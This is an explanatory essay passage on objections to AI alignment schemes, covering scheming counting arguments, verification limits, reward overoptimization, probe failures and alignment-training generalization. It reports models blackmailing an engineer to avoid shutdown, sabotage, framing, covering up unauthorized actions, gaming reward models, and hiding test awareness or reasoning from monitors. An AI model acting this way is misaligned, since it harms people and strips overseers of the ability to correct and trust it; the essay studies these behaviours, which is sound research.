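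Belrose and Pope point out that people could make the same argument about overfitting, where a neural network memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. A network that generalises has to give specific answers to questions it hasn't seen, while one that overfits can give any answers. So there are "more" networks that overfit, and by this argument training should produce one of them.

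They work this out for a network that learned to add two four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 × 10,000 possible questions and 19,999 possible sums. The network trained on 992 questions, which leaves it free to give any answer to the rest. The number of functions that get all the training questions right is therefore

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 10^430,096,561

The share of these that also get more than half of the other questions right was too small for standard high-precision software to compute, yet the network learned to add.

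Belrose and Pope argue that networks can represent the bad functions, which fit the training data but fail on new questions. They cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on questions outside the training set. The resulting networks scored almost perfectly in training and about 50 per cent on new questions, the same as guessing. Ordinary training reached 98.5 per cent on new questions. Many of the bad networks had parameters quite close to those of the good one, but ordinary training still didn't produce them.

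The missing premise is that training is equally likely to find each function. The chance of a bad result is the sum of the chances of all the bad functions, and it equals the *share* of functions that are bad only if every function has the same chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million bad functions and one good one fit the training data, but that training is ten million times as likely to find the good one as any particular bad one. The chance of getting the good one is then

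10,000,000 / (10,000,000 + 1,000,000) ≈ 91%

even though 99.9999 per cent of the functions are bad.

Creationists make the same mistake about evolution. Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* describes how they count the possible sequences of a protein, observe that hardly any of them work, and conclude that a random search couldn't find one that does. They are right about random search, since a protein of 100 amino acids has about 10^130 possible sequences, but natural selection keeps what works and builds on it.

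The comparison with overfitting refutes the argument as stated, but Belrose and Pope also put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Rejecting a bad argument for scheming doesn't justify such a low figure. They also need evidence that training avoids schemers as it avoids bad adders, and they briefly offer some. For instance, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape.

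Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he was more persuaded by a "hazy" version of the argument. In this version, there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up scheming, so people should take the possibility seriously unless they know why training won't select a schemer. Belrose and Pope answer that there also seem to be lots of ways to overfit. Their answer does less damage to the hazy version, whose conclusion is only that the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight. Before deep learning, researchers commonly expected networks with more parameters than data points to overfit. One commenter argued that they were right to expect trouble, and that overfitting went away only after people worked hard on techniques to prevent it. Nobody has yet developed techniques that do the same for scheming.

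Other critics repaired the argument by counting settings of a network's parameters instead of functions. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, pointed out that simple functions correspond to many more settings than complicated ones do. Addition is simple, so under the repaired argument people should expect a network to learn it, and the argument passes the test that the original failed.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, thought that it still pointed towards scheming. "The goal is helpfulness" takes longer to specify than "the goal is" followed by whatever random bits are in memory. An AI with a random goal would still do well in training if it were capable enough, because giving the right answers is the best way to get through training and pursue the goal afterwards. Byrnes accepted that scheming takes more computation than honesty, since the AI has to keep track of both the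 truth and its story, but thought this might be only very slight evidence against scheming.

A forum reviewer wasn't sure that this was still a counting argument. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every guess about its bias is wrong, but anyone can be confident that the chance of heads is close to 0.6. The reviewer asked what the counting adds once people weigh the possibilities by how likely each one is. He also gave an example in which the danger was real but small. Researchers trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to go right instead. When they moved the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games, the AI learned to collect it, even though an enormous number of other rules would also have fitted those games.

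The reviewer asked why the argument didn't also rule out image classifiers, speech synthesis and chatbots that follow instructions in languages their instruction training didn't cover. He worried that as a general objection to deep learning it "proves too much". Byrnes answered that the game-playing AI was incapable of scheming. His argument assumes an AI that understands its situation and can plan around it. Image classifiers can't do this, so their success doesn't count against his argument. The dispute is then about how strongly training favours one kind of capable AI over another, which nobody in the exchange calculated.

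### What Rice's theorem forbids

Some universal objections come with a proof. Several recent papers argue that nobody can verify an AI's alignment because of a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies the theorem to any Turing-complete AI, meaning one that can carry out every computation that any computer can.

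Rice's theorem is about properties of a program's behaviour, such as never printing a launch code. The theorem states that if some programs have such a property and others don't, no program can correctly report, for every possible program, whether that program has the property.

The proof relies on an earlier result by Alan Turing. Suppose a program H could always determine whether another program will eventually stop. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of H's answer. If H's answer is that D will stop, D runs forever, and otherwise D stops. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

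Now suppose somebody has a perfect checker for launch codes and wants to know whether some program P will stop. She writes a new program Q that does two things:

1. Run P and throw away anything it prints.
2. Print the launch code.

Q reaches its second step, printing the code, exactly when P stops. So the launch-code checker would also reveal whether P stops, and Turing showed that nothing can do that for every program. The same argument works for other properties if Q is given a suitable second step.

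Rice's theorem has a sound proof, so applying it to known successes can't refute it, but doing so helps show what it covers. Anyone can read a program that prints "hello" and stops, and verify that it will never print a launch code. This is consistent with the theorem, which only rules out a checker that works for *all* programs.

A program also doesn't have to be simple for people to verify something about it. Imagine a machine that runs any program a user types in, but passes all the output through a filter that deletes the launch code. The machine is Turing-complete, and users can run programs on it that nobody understands. An engineer can still prove that it never prints the code, because she only has to check the filter. So Rice's theorem doesn't imply that nobody can certify a particular Turing-complete AI. The difficulty is that nobody can write a filter for "harm" as they can for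 a launch code, and even the launch code filter would miss the code if a user printed it backwards.

Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow makes a related point in *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. He writes that Rice's theorem means people can't in general understand what programs do, but they still knew how most well-designed programs worked, or were supposed to work. With neural networks, he says, people can mostly look only at the inputs and outputs. That is a serious problem for alignment, but it comes from how developers make networks rather than from Rice's theorem, so interpretability research might reduce it without contradicting the theorem.

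The theorem does defeat one kind of scheme. A government can't build an automatic gatekeeper that approves every safe AI and rejects every unsafe one, whatever their design. It can build one that sometimes answers "don't know" and never approves anything unsafe. That gatekeeper will fail to approve some safe systems, as the title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) indicates, so developers who want approval would have to build systems it can assess. Human feedback, debate and ELK don't depend on a universal checker. The aim of ELK, for example, is to find a way to train one honest reporter, which doesn't require a program that can tell whether any given reporter is honest.

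Another way out is to limit how far ahead the verifier looks. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, proves in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) that no procedure can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will *ever* resist correction. His proof uses the same kind of trick as the launch-code example. But a verifier that looks only a fixed number of steps ahead can check safety efficiently, a case Nayebi calls a "decidable island". An AI that waits until after the last step checked to misbehave would still pass, so developers would have to keep repeating the check.

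*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) finds a set of such limits under which people can verify a tool-using agent, then shows that lifting any one of them makes the problem undecidable again.

Even when a checker is possible in principle, it may be too slow. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reports a proof by Agarwal that deciding whether a feed-forward network has a given alignment property on every input is NP-hard. Such a network passes each input through a fixed series of layers and always stops. NP-hard means that a fast method for this problem would also solve a huge range of others that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The paper adds that this doesn't make every restricted system hard to verify. Fortnow says that computer scientists no longer give up when they learn that a problem is this hard, because good tools now solve many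 practical cases of such problems, including finding the shortest route through a list of cities.

### A barrier that proofs can get past

In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay found an objection to a very large family of proofs. Like the test in this section, it works by applying an argument in a setting where its conclusion is false.

The proofs were attempts to settle whether P equals NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can *check* a proposed solution in polynomial time. For example, a person can quickly check a completed Sudoku, but solving a very large one may take far longer. Most experts think P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

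Baker, Gill and Solovay imagined giving every program an oracle, a box that answers any question of one chosen kind in a single step. Some proofs, including Turing's, still work when every program has one. If the oracle determines whether any *ordinary* program will stop, repeating Turing's trick with D shows that programs with the oracle still can't determine whether such programs will stop. The proof doesn't depend on how a program gets its answers, so it works with any oracle. Complexity theorists say that such a proof relativises.

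With one choice of oracle, P equals NP. This oracle solves any problem that a computer could solve using a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. A program can try every candidate solution to an NP problem within that limit by reusing the same memory for each one, so the oracle can solve the problem in one step.

With another choice of oracle, P and NP are different. For each length n, this oracle accepts either one secret string of n bits or none, and the problem is to decide whether there is one. Anyone who has the string can prove it exists by asking the oracle one question, but a program without it can only guess. For n = 100 there are about 10^30 possible strings, and a program allowed n³ questions can try only a million of them. Baker, Gill and Solovay chose the secret strings so that every fast program gets some case wrong.

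Suppose somebody offers a proof that P and NP are different, and the proof would work with any oracle. It would then work with the first oracle, where P and NP are the same, so it must contain a mistake. A similar proof that they are equal would fail with the second oracle, where they differ. A referee can reject either proof without finding the error, as a physicist rejects a perpetual motion machine. Gasarch writes in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that relativising techniques can't resolve the question because both kinds of oracle exist.

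The objection covers every relativising proof, including those nobody has written yet. To escape it, a proof has to use some fact about computation that stops being true when programs have certain oracles.

Researchers met that condition around 1990, when they proved a different result, IP = PSPACE. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. IP contains those for which a powerful but untrustworthy prover can convince a fast checker of the right answer by answering a series of partly random questions. The theorem states that the two classes are the same. Aaronson, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *A Relativizing MIP for BQP*, recall that Fortnow and Michael Sipser had found an oracle with which IP doesn't even contain coNP, a class that lies inside PSPACE with any oracle. So no proof of IP = PSPACE could relativise.

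The proof gets around the objection by turning logic into arithmetic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the formula "x and y" becomes x × y, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. The checker can then put in numbers with no logical meaning, such as 7, and a prover who has lied will almost certainly give an inconsistent answer at a randomly chosen number. The checker needs the written formula to do this, so the method doesn't work with an oracle, which gives answers without a formula.

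This directly affects debate, an alignment scheme whose theory comes from interactive proofs like these. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) points out that IP = PSPACE doesn't carry over to debates that consult human judgement as an oracle. Nobody can write out human judgement as a formula. The barrier thus explains why a builder who wants to use this theory for questions about what people would approve of needs a different proof.

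Turning logic into arithmetic has limits too. In *Barriers to proving P!=NP and moving this blog*, Scott Aaronson shared a talk about a barrier called algebrization, which he had found with Avi Wigderson. Before that, he said, a proof that P and NP differ had to overcome two barriers, relativisation and natural proofs. Algebrization is a third, and it applies to many proofs that get past relativisation.

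Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich described the natural proofs barrier in the 1990s. Many proofs that a function is hard to compute look for a property that is easy to recognise, that most functions have, and that no easily computed function has. The barrier is that if strong enough cryptography exists, there is no such property.

### The proof that VP ≠ VNP

In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. It concerns two quantities that people can calculate from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are

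determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

The two formulas have many more terms for larger grids but still differ only in their signs. A computer can find the determinant quickly. The new theorem, VP ≠ VNP, implies that no method using only a polynomial number of additions and multiplications can find the permanent.

In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) says that both proofs compress the problem and finish with diagonalisation, the technique behind Turing's program D. He thinks this should let them evade the natural proofs barrier. Diagonalisation constructs a particular case that defeats every fast method, so it doesn't need a property that most functions share. He suspects there is also an explanation of how the proofs get past an algebraic version of relativisation, but doesn't yet know what it is. His first commenter asked whether such a version exists.

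In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow explains that the result doesn't settle P versus NP because methods that only add and multiply may be much weaker than ordinary programs. For example, a fast randomised program can tell whether such a method always produces zero, but the corresponding question about even simple logical formulas is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in NP. He concludes that the proof doesn't provide a technique for handling the full power of computation. Aaronson raised his confidence that P and NP differ only from 95 to 96 per cent, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3.

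### A limit on agreement

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, looks for barriers of this kind in alignment itself, treating it as a problem of reaching agreement among N agents, some human and some AI, on M objectives. Each objective gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages. They succeed if, for each objective, any two of them expect scores within ε of each other, with probability greater than 1 − δ.

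For his first result, Nayebi assumes that the agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and can communicate without errors. He proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, they must still exchange a number of bits that grows at least as fast as

M × N² × log(1/ε)

Doubling the number of objectives doubles this figure, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable.

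But people reach agreement about a few things every day, so the conclusion must depend on M, the number of objectives, being very large. Ignoring the formula's omitted constant factor, two agents with a million objectives and an ε of one in a thousand require about 40 million bits of communication, or five megabytes, roughly the size of a song file. The amount of communication becomes exponential only if the number of objectives does, for example if people need a separate objective for every state of a complicated world. The theorem doesn't establish that human values require that many objectives. It also covers the worst case, and human values may have a structure that allows agreement with less communication.

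A reader of Nayebi's forum post about the work suggested that a model might learn most human values from its training text and then need only a short pointer to them. Nayebi replied that this doesn't avoid the bound, because the model still has to get the bits from somewhere. The reader agreed, but noted that 30 trillion tokens of text contain about 10^15 bits, and that some bits are much easier to get than others.

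Nayebi's second main result assumes that agents have limited computing power and can learn about an objective and about each other's beliefs only by taking samples and evaluating them. If two agents' beliefs differ slightly because of a rare event, the number of samples they need to notice grows exponentially, in the worst case, with the number of possible states. Nayebi infers that reward hacking, in which an AI earns reward in ways its developers didn't intend, is inevitable somewhere in a large enough world.

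Nayebi's theorem treats the objectives as black boxes that the agents can't read. Someone who tested the machine's launch-code filter only by running random programs would need a vast number of runs to find a rare fault, while an engineer who read the filter's code wouldn't need any. The theorem doesn't cover methods that read the objectives, much as the 1975 barrier doesn't cover the proof of IP = PSPACE. Nayebi suggests looking deliberately for failures where they would do the most harm instead of trying to cover every state equally.

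Suppose two agents with limited computing power share the same starting beliefs and have one objective. They only have to come within half the length of the scale of each other, and to succeed half the time. Nayebi calculates that they could still need far more steps than there are atoms in the universe. Yet two friends can agree this roughly about a film in a few seconds. The number is an *upper* bound on one particular procedure, in which the agents imitate perfectly rational ones closely enough to pass a statistical test, so it doesn't show that agreement has to take that long.

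Nayebi also offers a way to keep M small. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, he replaces "all human values" with five objectives and never lets the agent sacrifice an earlier one for a later one: defer to people, keep its off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and pursue its task. When a reader asked whether "don't kill all the humans" should be on the list, Nayebi answered that it fits under avoiding irreversible effects, since killing everyone would remove many future chances to intervene. He proves that an agent that follows these priorities will accept correction, and he bounds how often it will fail if it has learned them imperfectly. He considers it an open empirical question how much it would take to get today's language models to follow them.

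## Universal objections that were tested on trained models

A theorem like Nayebi's can show that something will go wrong somewhere, but not how soon or how badly in an actual trained model. Researchers have tested three objections that each seemed to apply to every scheme of a certain kind. In each case, they first had to replace a vague remark with a testable prediction.

### Pushing a measure too far

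Goodhart's law is the saying that "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It could undermine training from human feedback because people can't rate every answer a model gives during training. Developers instead train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and then train the language model to score well with it. A critic can object that the language model will learn to get high scores without giving answers people prefer. The objection applies to any scheme that optimises a measurement, and if the results look good, the critic can always say that nobody has optimised hard enough yet.

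The objection predicts that as developers optimise harder against a reward model, the answers should at some point get worse while their scores keep improving. Finding that point requires measuring the answers' true quality at every stage, which would take an enormous number of human ratings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model judged 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of those judgements to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

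They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. For both methods, Gao and colleagues measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two models give every answer with the same probability and grows as they differ. They took d to be the square root of the KL divergence and found that these curves fitted the gold score R:

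best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is zero before any optimisation. Roughly, α describes how much the answers improve at first and β how strongly the damage builds up. Both depend on the method and the reward model. The second curve can't be right very close to zero, where it would be infinitely steep, but the alternatives the researchers tried were worse at predicting results further from zero.

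For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows directly from n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With 1,000 answers to choose from, this is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91, so d is 2.43. If α is 1 and β is 0.2 (invented values), the gold score is 2.43 × (1 − 0.2 × 2.43), or about 1.25.

| Answers to choose from | KL | d | Gold score if α = 1 and β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
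| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, which in this example means choosing from about 1,400 answers. Choosing from 200 billion would give no improvement over sampling a single answer.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to 1,000 answers. The formula predicted the results well when they later ran the experiment with up to 60,000. Few universal objections have led to a prediction this exact.

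The curves are averages over many questions, and the results for a single question can be much stranger. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small reward model choosing from ten answers picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Out of a hundred answers, it picked one about a tornado, which scored −0.34. Out of 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole. The gold model scored that slightly higher than the sponge, so it is evidently a rather odd substitute for a person.

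Unlike the saying, these results help a builder choose between schemes. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so developers could optimise further against them before doing harm. More comparisons helped too, though with fewer than about 2,000 a reward model was barely better than guessing. Gao and colleagues also calculated the benefit of stopping several times to collect fresh labels and train a new reward model. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, covering the distance d in k equal rounds adds

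β × d × log k

to the final gold score. They hadn't tested this, and said it must break down if the rounds become too short. A penalty for moving away from the original model, which many developers use as a safeguard, did no more for the gold score than stopping early would have done.

Some developers train the language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the objection still applies, even though there is no separate reward model to exploit. The researchers used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality, and the reinforcement learning curve fitted their results well. A simple quadratic in d, the same kind of curve as the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers didn't remove the problem, and might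 even have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, provide one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence that developers allow, the best achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

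The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. Developers could usefully optimise further when K is well below log M, but when K is well above it, they are optimising more than their data can support. Aouad and colleagues proved this for a simplified problem in which the quality of each answer is drawn independently from a bell curve. They then tested the claim about data on real models, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion.

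Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 multiplies √log M by only 1.4, so improvement from extra data should slow drastically, and it did. For the smallest reward model, the predicted curve explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold scores, while a straight line explained 57.1 per cent. A plain logarithm explained 99.0 per cent, and the square root fit clearly better only for the larger reward models. Developers can now use the size of their dataset to estimate when to stop, which they couldn't do from the saying alone.

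Aouad and colleagues also mention other researchers' partial remedies, such as combining several reward models and treating uncertain scores pessimistically. A complete remedy is much harder. According to an earlier proof they cite, except in trivial cases, a proxy is safe under any amount of optimisation only if it ranks every possible policy in the same order as the true reward.

Both gold-model studies treat the gold model's score as the truth, but a human rater may prefer an answer that only looks good. Their curves therefore leave out an important danger, the harm done by a human simulator, which would score well even under a perfect model of the rater.

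### Finding what a model knows without labels

Developers who don't trust a model's answers can try to read its knowledge from its activations. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input and outputs, for example, the probability that a statement is true. A critic can object that a probe can't distinguish knowledge from other features. Even if it is accurate on the questions people can check, it may have found a feature that usually accompanies the truth but will later stop doing so.

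Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a method, contrast-consistent search, that seemed to answer this. It needs no labels. The researcher writes each question twice, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for each version. If the model knows the answer, its probabilities for the two versions should add up to one. The method looks for a probe with this property by minimising, over all the questions, the sum of

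[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first term penalises inconsistency and the second penalises uncertainty. A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0 + 0.01, while one that outputs 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0 + 0.25. Burns and colleagues thought that few features other than knowledge would have a low loss.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions can score perfectly. Take the property of containing the letter z. A probe could output 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" whenever the question contains a z, and the reverse whenever it doesn't. Its two probabilities always add up to one and it never hesitates, so its loss is zero, although it knows nothing about cats. A second theorem starts from any probe at all and shows how to turn it into one that gives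 any chosen set of answers with exactly the same loss. (This one uses a slightly corrected version of the formula.)

The theorems show that such probes can exist, but not that the method will find them. Training might still happen to produce probes that detect knowledge, so Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on several language models, including the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. The probes had to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. Without these words, contrast-consistent search and two other label-free methods classified the reviews well. With them, accuracy fell to 50 per cent, no better than guessing. The two other methods had learned to detect which word was added, as had many of the contrast-consistent probes, some with perfect accuracy.

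Real data is unlikely to contain anything so contrived, so in the next experiment the prompt stated the opinion of a character called Alice. The probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment. In another experiment, Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, but the prompt didn't state her answer to the final question. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes predicted what she would say. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values. The two other label-free methods mostly gave the right answer.

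This resembles the human simulator, which reports what a person would believe. But Farquhar and colleagues noted that in the experiment where Alice's opinion appeared in the prompt, the probes might only have been detecting whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared twice.

Rohin Shah, whose all-purpose failure story Christiano had found too general to use, co-wrote the paper. This time the failure story had all its parts filled in, and it did separate some schemes from others. Ordinary probes trained with correct labels worked well in all the experiments. But someone has to know the right answers to provide those labels, and no one will know them for facts that only a superhuman model has learned. Farquhar and colleagues thought it was unclear which of the two approaches faced the harder problem.

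They also turned their experiments into sanity checks for later methods. A researcher adds a distracting feature to the prompts, then measures how well the probe predicts that feature and how well it predicts the truth. They guessed that better methods would pass the banana test but would still fail to distinguish a model's own beliefs from those of people it can simulate. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each set of beliefs will be about as consistent as knowledge is.

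Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (May 2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a different method that also needs no labels. One copy of the language model learns to describe an activation in words. Another learns to rebuild the activation from the description, and training rewards them when the rebuilt version is close to the original. Anthropic's researchers used this method before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it, and they corroborated their findings with other methods. AI agents that had these descriptions also beat the alternatives at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

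This is much more useful, and a written description can record whose opinion something is, which a single probability can't. But the training explicitly rewards a description only for helping to rebuild the activation, not for being faithful. The 2023 objection therefore still applies in a modified form, and Alice would be a good test of it.

### Training on one thing and testing on another

Developers usually respond to bad behaviour by training the model on examples of good behaviour. A critic can reply that alignment training fixes behaviour only in the situations it covers. If the model behaves well in a new situation, the critic can say that the situation wasn't new enough. The objection becomes testable once someone specifies in advance which situations count as training and which as tests.

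Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, did this at Anthropic. An earlier study had put models in fictional dilemmas where they could protect themselves or their goals by acting unethically, and Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The new experiments used Claude models whose training text was written before Anthropic published those scenarios, so the models couldn't recognise them. The main test averaged the rates of misbehaviour in scenarios that tempted the models to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

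The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples very similar to the test, in which the AI always resisted temptation. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. They then produced examples in which the AI explained its ethical reasons instead of just getting on with its work, and the rate fell to about 3 per cent. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1 per cent.

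Up to this point the evidence fit the critic's objection, because training on imitations of the test had also failed to reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues thought such training was risky because it could hide a problem on the developers' main test without solving it. They saw something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that was trained on these imitations. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on them.

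The researchers also tried training on conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, with no goal of its own to protect and no actions to take. After training on about 3 million tokens of this material (a token is a word or part of one), the model did as well on the test as it had with 85 million tokens of imitation tests. It also had the best overall score on the audits.

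This contradicts the objection in its universal form, since the training carried over to something it didn't cover. It also gives developers a reason to prefer one kind of training data to another. But the subject of the conversations wasn't enough on its own. Before using each answer, the researchers had Claude rewrite it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no extra training.

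Training on even less similar material also carried over. In one experiment, documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how an AI should behave, then put them through identical alignment training. Models trained on documents about different specifications could end up with different values.

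In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested a wider range of problems by having AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't trained against, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Researchers already knew how to measure all ten failures, which makes them easier to address than failures nobody has noticed.

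People at Anthropic don't regard the matter as settled. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also noted that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

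Lindsey's statement is compatible with the May results, which show that some training carries over but don't show that most of it does. A critic who accepts both has to give up the word "only" and predict which training won't carry over. Kutasov and colleagues have a partial answer. They think Claude 4 misbehaved because nearly all of its training in good conduct was ordinary chat, so when it had to act on its own it fell back on what it had learned from stories about AI. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude, which supports this explanation. But they say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work, so they can't yet predict reliably how far training with a new method will carry over.

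### What today's models can't show

One trained model can refute a claim about all models. If training on advice about other people's dilemmas made Claude Sonnet 4 behave better in its own, then it is false that alignment training never carries over. But results from a present-day model can't show that the same training will work on a much more capable one. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence about how their methods scale, and a 4.7-fold increase in size is small compared with the gap between today's models and a superintelligent one.

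Some failures also require abilities that the models in these experiments didn't have. Gao and colleagues expected their curves to miss cases where a model deliberately manipulates its reward model, because the models they trained couldn't do this. They warned that the curves might break down once models can. They also compared only two sizes of language model, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one didn't overoptimise more than the smaller one, but this is weak evidence about a model thousands of times larger.

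More capable models may also make the tests less informative. A model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested, and Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised a test without saying so. Developers often check for this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so this check is becoming less useful.

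The theorems of Farquhar and colleagues don't have this weakness, because they are about the formula that the probe minimises and hold for a model of any size. But neither the theorems nor the experiments can show which feature a probe will find in a more capable model.

This is why people can agree about present models and still disagree about future ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) thinks most current language models are "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about later ones. An optimist can't refute him with more good results from current models, since he already expects them. Researchers have to rely partly on their judgement when they assess claims about systems that nobody can test yet.

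### How well people judge safety proposals

In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton measured how far that judgement can be trusted. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety experiments, and asked ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, spending about six minutes on it, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

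Before the discussions, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals, researchers in the other pair agreed 53 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't improve overall agreement, which was 49 per cent afterwards. But when a researcher still felt strongly confident after discussing a set of proposals, others agreed 68 per cent of the time.

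Baig and colleagues built their test from these confident judgements. They kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that an experienced researcher would choose the preferred proposal in 77 per cent of them. Baig and colleagues think this estimate is slightly too low because they usually had to compare scores from different people, as often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. Claude Fable 5, the best of the AI models they tested, chose the preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time, narrowly better than chance. None of the other models did clearly better than chance.

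The 77 per cent is easy to misread as the share of good research that experts can recognise. It describes agreement between experts on pairs where one of them already saw a clear difference, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which was better. Suppose that each pair does have a better proposal, and that every researcher finds it with the same probability q, independently of the others. Two researchers then agree with probability

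q² + (1 − q)²

If researchers' errors are independent, 77 per cent agreement would mean that each researcher is right about 87 per cent of the time, and 53 per cent agreement would mean about 62 per cent. Both accuracy estimates are too high if the researchers share a mistaken assumption, because their errors then aren't independent.

Models do much better when an experiment can settle who is right. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had AI models and 24 human experts design series of experiments on eight AI research tasks, each with a measurable score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the same score as the best human expert with less than half as much computing power for its experiments.

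Both studies used research tasks rather than complete alignment schemes, which are probably harder to judge because their outcomes are further away. A critic who feels sure after a few minutes that a scheme is hopeless may well be right, but the evidence from TASTE suggests that another experienced researcher could easily feel the opposite.
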